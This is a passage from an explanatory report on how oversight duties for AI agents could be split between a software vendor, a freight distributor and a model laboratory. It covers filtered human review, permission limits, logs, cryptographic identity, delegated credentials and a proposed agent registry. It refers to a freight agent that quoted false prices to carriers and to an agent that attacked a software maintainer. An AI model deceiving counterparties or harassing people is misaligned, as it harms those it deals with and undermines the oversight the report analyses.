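With the random sample, the reviewer catches about one harmful action every twelve days. With the filter, the reviewer catches 18 times as many in the same five hours. Reviewing everything would take more than twelve full-time employees and catch only slightly more than using the filter.

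If reviewers cost $40 an hour, filtered review costs $200 a day, or about $139 for each harm it stops. Reviewing everything costs $4,000 a day, and the extra $3,800 stops only 0.16 more harms, or $23,750 for each one. If a harmful action costs someone $5,000, like the false prices in the earlier negligence example, filtered review is well worth paying for but the additional review isn't.

The formula treats the detection rate as fixed, which favors full review. If reading 2,000 actions a day tired the reviewers so much that *d* fell to 0.4, they would catch 0.8 harms, little more than half of what the filtered review catches. Reviewers might also become less attentive when checking a random sample, since it would contain a harmful action only once every ten days.

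The filter leaves 1,900 actions a day unreviewed, and about every five days one of them is harmful. Someone who checked a random 100 of these each day would come across a harmful action only about once every 95 days, so random audits are a slow way to discover what the filter misses. Complaints from carriers or planted errors might reveal it sooner.

This calculation is a reason to divide monitoring between the companies. The software firm sees how its agents fail across many customers and can build the filter. The distributor's staff can better judge what the filter flags because they may know that one carrier always quotes in euros or that a large order in November is normal. For some harms, such as false prices, an automatic check is enough without human review.

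### Tools for oversight and who would run them

In *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) point out that the EU's AI Act and the 2023 risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, set out principles without examining specific technical measures. They propose choosing controls according to what an agent can do. Their list of capabilities includes delegating to other agents, communicating officially with outsiders and making business transactions, and the freight agent does all three. They accept that significant risk is likely to remain even after a company has added several controls.

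Permission limits are probably the most useful of these controls, because they work before anything goes wrong. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and enforcing this in software rather than through instructions. If the subagent shouldn't sign contracts, the firm should remove its access to the signing tool, since the agent might ignore or lose track of an instruction. The distributor should set the limits, and the firm should build the software that enforces them. The drugmaker MSD applies a version of this to software it buys, by default confining any agents included with it to the vendor's own systems.

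Logs allow oversight after an agent has acted. The software firm has to build the logging, and the distributor will usually hold the logs, even when they are evidence against it. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data privacy technology, records each step of its own payroll agent, including any actions that its software blocked, in a ledger designed to reveal tampering. An outside company could keep such a record for the distributor and its carriers.

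A log is much more useful if it shows which agent did what. IMDA recommends that every agent have a unique identity that others can verify cryptographically, and that the organisation tie this identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. The distributor would keep a central list of its agents and their permissions. This is difficult because most identity systems were designed for individual people and don't work well for an agent that acts for several users at once or starts its own subagents.

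A *delegated credential* defines what an agent may do, which its identity alone doesn't settle. At Terminal 3, the human resources director issues one to the payroll agent before each monthly run. It specifies which employees' records the agent may access, which expenses it may accept and the most it may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

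The distributor could do the same for the freight subagent. A credential might let it negotiate with 60 named carriers until Friday and commit to no more than $50,000. IMDA recommends that such permissions generally be non-transferable, so the subagent would need its own credential and couldn't inherit the main agent's authority. These measures wouldn't have made the quoted price true, because an agent with a verified identity can still lie while staying within its credential.

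Credentials also leave a legal question open. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) observes that current protocols can show that an agent exists and had technical authorisation to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it that authority. The paper proposes an independent registry, with a role for government, that would link each AI system to at least one identified person or company. Software would check the legal limits on an agent each time it acted, and revoking the agent's authority would work as a legal kill switch.

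A registry would have helped Scott Shambaugh, the Matplotlib maintainer, who couldn't find out who was running the agent that attacked him. But a person who wants to stay anonymous won't register voluntarily. Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents, which would make registration hard to avoid. Thousands of websites would then have to tell agents from people reliably. The proposal is at an early stage, and they list empirical testing among the open questions.

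### Cost, privacy and concentration of control

People buy agents to save work, and Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge that effective oversight can be expensive enough to defeat that purpose. If the freight agent saves the distributor $150 a day and filtered review costs $200, the distributor is better off without the agent or the review. That isn't necessarily bad, since the agent may have saved money only because carriers were paying for its mistakes. But a fixed requirement, such as two reviewers for every agent, would shut out small companies with harmless uses. The duty should grow with the possible harm, as Article 14 allows.

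Privacy is a harder problem, because better oversight usually means recording more. The driver-hiring agent's logs might contain a driver's explanation that she can't work nights because of an illness. Article 26 makes how long deployers keep logs subject to data protection law, but the reviewer may still need to read that message to judge whether the agent treated the driver fairly. Terminal 3 avoids some of this exposure by giving its payroll agent reference numbers instead of salaries or bank details. That works for payroll calculations, but an agent that has to judge applications probably couldn't do so from reference numbers alone.

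Reviewers lose some privacy too. IMDA suggests measuring their response times and using data analysis to find reviewers whose decisions differ from the norm. This could catch a reviewer who approves everything, but it could also pressure the one who often says no.

If oversight duties always went to the company with the most power and knowledge, a few laboratories and large software firms would hold most of them. To monitor the freight agent closely, the software firm would have to see what its customers pay their carriers, and some of those customers compete with each other. A firm that can stop an agent for safety reasons can also stop it during a dispute over a bill. A registry raises the same concern on a larger scale, because whoever can revoke an agent's registration can stop a business from using it to trade. Blycha and colleagues leave open how to govern their registry.

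The best protection is for the distributor to keep routine control, including the ordinary stop button and the decision about who reads its messages. The software firm should be able to halt the agent remotely only for a serious fault, such as one that affects many customers, and should have to explain why. Filters can often run on the distributor's systems and report to the firm only the number and type of problems they find. The firm would then learn less about unusual failures, but that seems a reasonable tradeoff for preventing one supplier from seeing a whole industry's negotiations.

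### Oversight duties in the freight example

The table gives each duty to the company that can carry it out most effectively, and notes where that company needs help from another.

| Duty | Party best placed to hold it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Software firm | It can test the whole agent, including its tools and subagents, before any customer uses it. It needs the laboratory's results on how the model behaves. |
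| Permission limits | Distributor | It knows which carriers the agent should contact and how much money it may commit. The firm has to build limits that the agent can't change. |
| Monitoring | Software firm for automatic checks, distributor for flagged messages | The firm can compare every quoted price with the rate tool's results. The distributor's staff can judge whether an unusual message makes business sense. |
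| Stopping | Distributor | It can halt its own agent at once and knows which shipments would be left without a carrier. The firm should step in when a serious fault affects many customers. |
| Reporting | Distributor | Carriers will complain to it first. It should tell the firm, which can warn its other customers and the laboratory. |
| Repair | Software firm | It can add a price check for every customer in one update. Making the model less inclined to deceive is a job for the laboratory. |
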